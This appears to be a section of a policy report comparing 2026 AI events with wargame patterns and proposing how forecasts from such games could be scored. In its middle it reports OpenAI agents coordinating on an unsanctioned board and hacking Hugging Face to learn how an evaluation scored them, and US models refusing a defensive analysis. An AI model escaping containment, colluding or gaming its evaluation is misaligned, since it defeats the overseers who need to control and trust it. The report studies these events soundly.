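Several events of 2026 resemble events in the games. The table compares them with the closest patterns from the games. The second pattern comes from RAND's Robot Insurgency, and the rest come from Intelligence Rising.

| Event | Pattern in the games | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | States and companies often order cyberattacks and steal AI secrets | Does not test it |
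| Washington and Beijing agree to set up an AI incident channel | All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing | Fits, weakly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No team delayed the most advanced AI over safety | Contradicts a broad version, does not test the finding itself |
| The United States accuses Chinese firms of distillation | Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events | Fits loosely |
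| The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out | US companies and government clash over autonomous weapons, and in quite a few games strike a bargain | The clash fits, the bargain has not followed |
| AI leaders call for slower development | Someone championed safety in almost every game | Fits, but does not test whether anyone slows down |

METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes the July attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined in hacking Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. No team in Intelligence Rising plays the AI, and teams ordered the cyberattacks in its findings, so the July attack is not evidence about how often states steal from each other. Robot Insurgency does start with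 AI agents attacking on their own, but RAND's researchers chose that premise.

The players' advice to work with China is easier to compare with events. The White House at first said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. By mid-November they were still developing the channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

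RAND's players should not get much credit for foreseeing this. The governments had already agreed in May to hold a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) notes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, so the attack did not start the diplomacy. The idea of a hotline between rivals was also more than sixty years old. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Players wanted a channel in place before a crisis began, but this channel was not in place by then.

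*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Leading American models had refused the task because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, so Hugging Face did not need either government's agreement, and the episode does not show whether the two governments would cooperate in an emergency.

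OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the clearest contradiction of the games' results. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped a planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. If the games had shown that leading companies in a race never hold back a model over safety, this case would have shown that they were wrong.

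The finding in Intelligence Rising applies only to the most advanced AI in the game, whose deployment could win the race. GPT-6.1 Astra was an ordinary step up from earlier models. OpenAI released its successor in November, so the delay probably set the company back by only weeks. A month passes in 75 seconds of play, so a facilitator would hardly notice a team that waited that long.

The sharpest public quarrel between the US and Chinese governments over AI has been about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, three US agencies said that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears"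 and, in the same statement, called for more cooperation between the two countries. China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

This resembles the thefts in Intelligence Rising, where a trailing bloc often stole from the leader. However, querying a model through premium subscriptions is very different from breaking in and copying its weights, and China rejects the accusation. Successful theft in the games often destabilised the end of the race, whereas the American and Chinese presidents agreed on an AI dialogue less than three weeks after the American accusation. That is only mild evidence against the pattern, since neither side thought the race was about to end.

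The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic resembles a more specific pattern in Intelligence Rising, where the US government often asked American companies to develop autonomous weapons. Some refused, but in quite a few games companies agreed in exchange for resources or favourable policy, and many times they did the research in secret. In reality, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The games got the subject of the dispute right, but their designers could have taken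 it from the news, since Google had already said in 2018, after its staff protested, that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Company players in Intelligence Rising also spent much of their time warning governments, then kept racing. We can't tell from public statements whether real companies will do the same. At a Senate hearing on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack, senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After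 OpenAI Hack*).

### What a match after the fact is worth

AI games can match real events by luck, just as older wargames could. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort their recurring storylines into twelve clusters, so comparing each cluster with five events gives 60 chances of a match. News coverage adds to the problem because journalists report accusations and lawsuits but not thefts that never happened.

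Some patterns are vague enough to fit opposite events. In Intelligence Rising, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, and the governments did not renew them until 2026. A supporter of the game can cite that gap as evidence for the pattern, while a critic can cite a Republican president's agreement to the incident channel as evidence against it.

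A loose match between a game and later events is weak evidence that the game is realistic, because those events may have been likely anyway. Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident that Intelligence Rising captures how AI races work. If it does, the chance that Washington would accuse Chinese firms of taking American AI capabilities in 2026 might be 95%. If it doesn't, the chance might still be 90%, since American officials and companies had made similar accusations before. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so seeing the accusation should raise the forecaster's confidence only from 50% to 51%.

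The sharper a prediction is, the more its failure should lower confidence in the theory behind it. Suppose the designers had written in 2024 that no leading company would hold back a major model over safety in the next two years. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would then have been strong evidence against their theory. If such a delay had a 5% chance of happening if the theory was right and a 30% chance otherwise, confidence in the theory should fall from 50% to 14%. The designers made no such prediction, so the event should lower confidence in their theory only a little. For the same reason, they deserve little credit where the game matched real events.

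Memory can't make up for missing records. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to events that happened than they had. Facilitators who look back on 43 games after a crisis are likely to remember the ones that resembled it.

Real diplomacy can also be better evidence than any of the games. Suppose governments that will eventually sign a binding agreement are twice as likely to set up an incident channel as governments that won't. The announcement of a channel should then raise a 20% forecast of an agreement to 33%, while one failed negotiation in the less informative game would lower the same forecast by only four points.

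### What an exercise should publish

Even a prediction written down beforehand can be scored properly only if it has a probability, a deadline and a clear rule for what counts as correct. The September summit shows why the rule matters. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese government's English statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls the subject "AI". Governments that describe their agreement on a word differently could also disagree about whether they had cooperated, so "the United States and China cooperate on AI" is too vague to score. A better prediction would be "By 31 December 2027, both governments will have publicly confirmed using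 the incident channel for a real AI incident."

Many of the predictions that games produce are conditional, such as a claim that China will attack if it learns that an American company is about to win. Organisers should state the condition as precisely as the outcome and cancel the prediction if the condition never arises. They also need questions that will resolve soon. Questions in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open for about 100 days on average, and an exercise about 2030 could include several that long.

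Players should give their probabilities both before and after the game, because a forecast made only afterwards can't show what playing added. Better still, organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants the same briefing and discussion time, but no roles. If the players' forecasts then proved no more accurate than the other group's, the role-play would have added nothing to accuracy.

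The Brier score measures how much a bad update worsens a forecast. For the forecaster who moved from 20% to 6% after a failed negotiation, the score improves from 0.08 to about 0.01 if the states don't sign an agreement, but worsens from 1.28 to 1.77 if they do. One wrong update of this kind cancels out nearly seven right ones, so a few early successes would be poor grounds for trusting a game.

Alongside the predictions, organisers should release a record of every run, including the ones that went nowhere:

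- the full rules and briefing, and any changes between runs
- who facilitated, what kind of people played each role, and whether they knew one another
- what each side offered, whether the other accepted, and who broke any agreement
- which results came from the players, which from dice and which from the facilitator's judgement

With such a record, outsiders could replace words like "often" with counts and estimate how strongly results correlate across games run by the same facilitator. Organisers of secret exercises could leave sealed predictions with an outside body and open them after the deadline.

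Scoring predictions also requires good records of real events. Painter (2026), METR's president, said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face agents' motives comes from METR's investigation. If companies don't disclose such incidents, predictions about them will go unscored or, worse, be counted as false alarms.

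Designers are badly placed to choose the questions alone, since they can pick ones their game is sure to get right. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets on the issues that divide them and keep scorecards that give both sides a reason to honour the result. The designers of Intelligence Rising could do this with a sceptic who thinks their rules produce the races. Before the next set of games, each side would write down how often talks in the game should fail if real governments are likely to agree, and how often if they are not. The two sides would then have settled the likelihood ratio, or would at least know how far they disagree about it.
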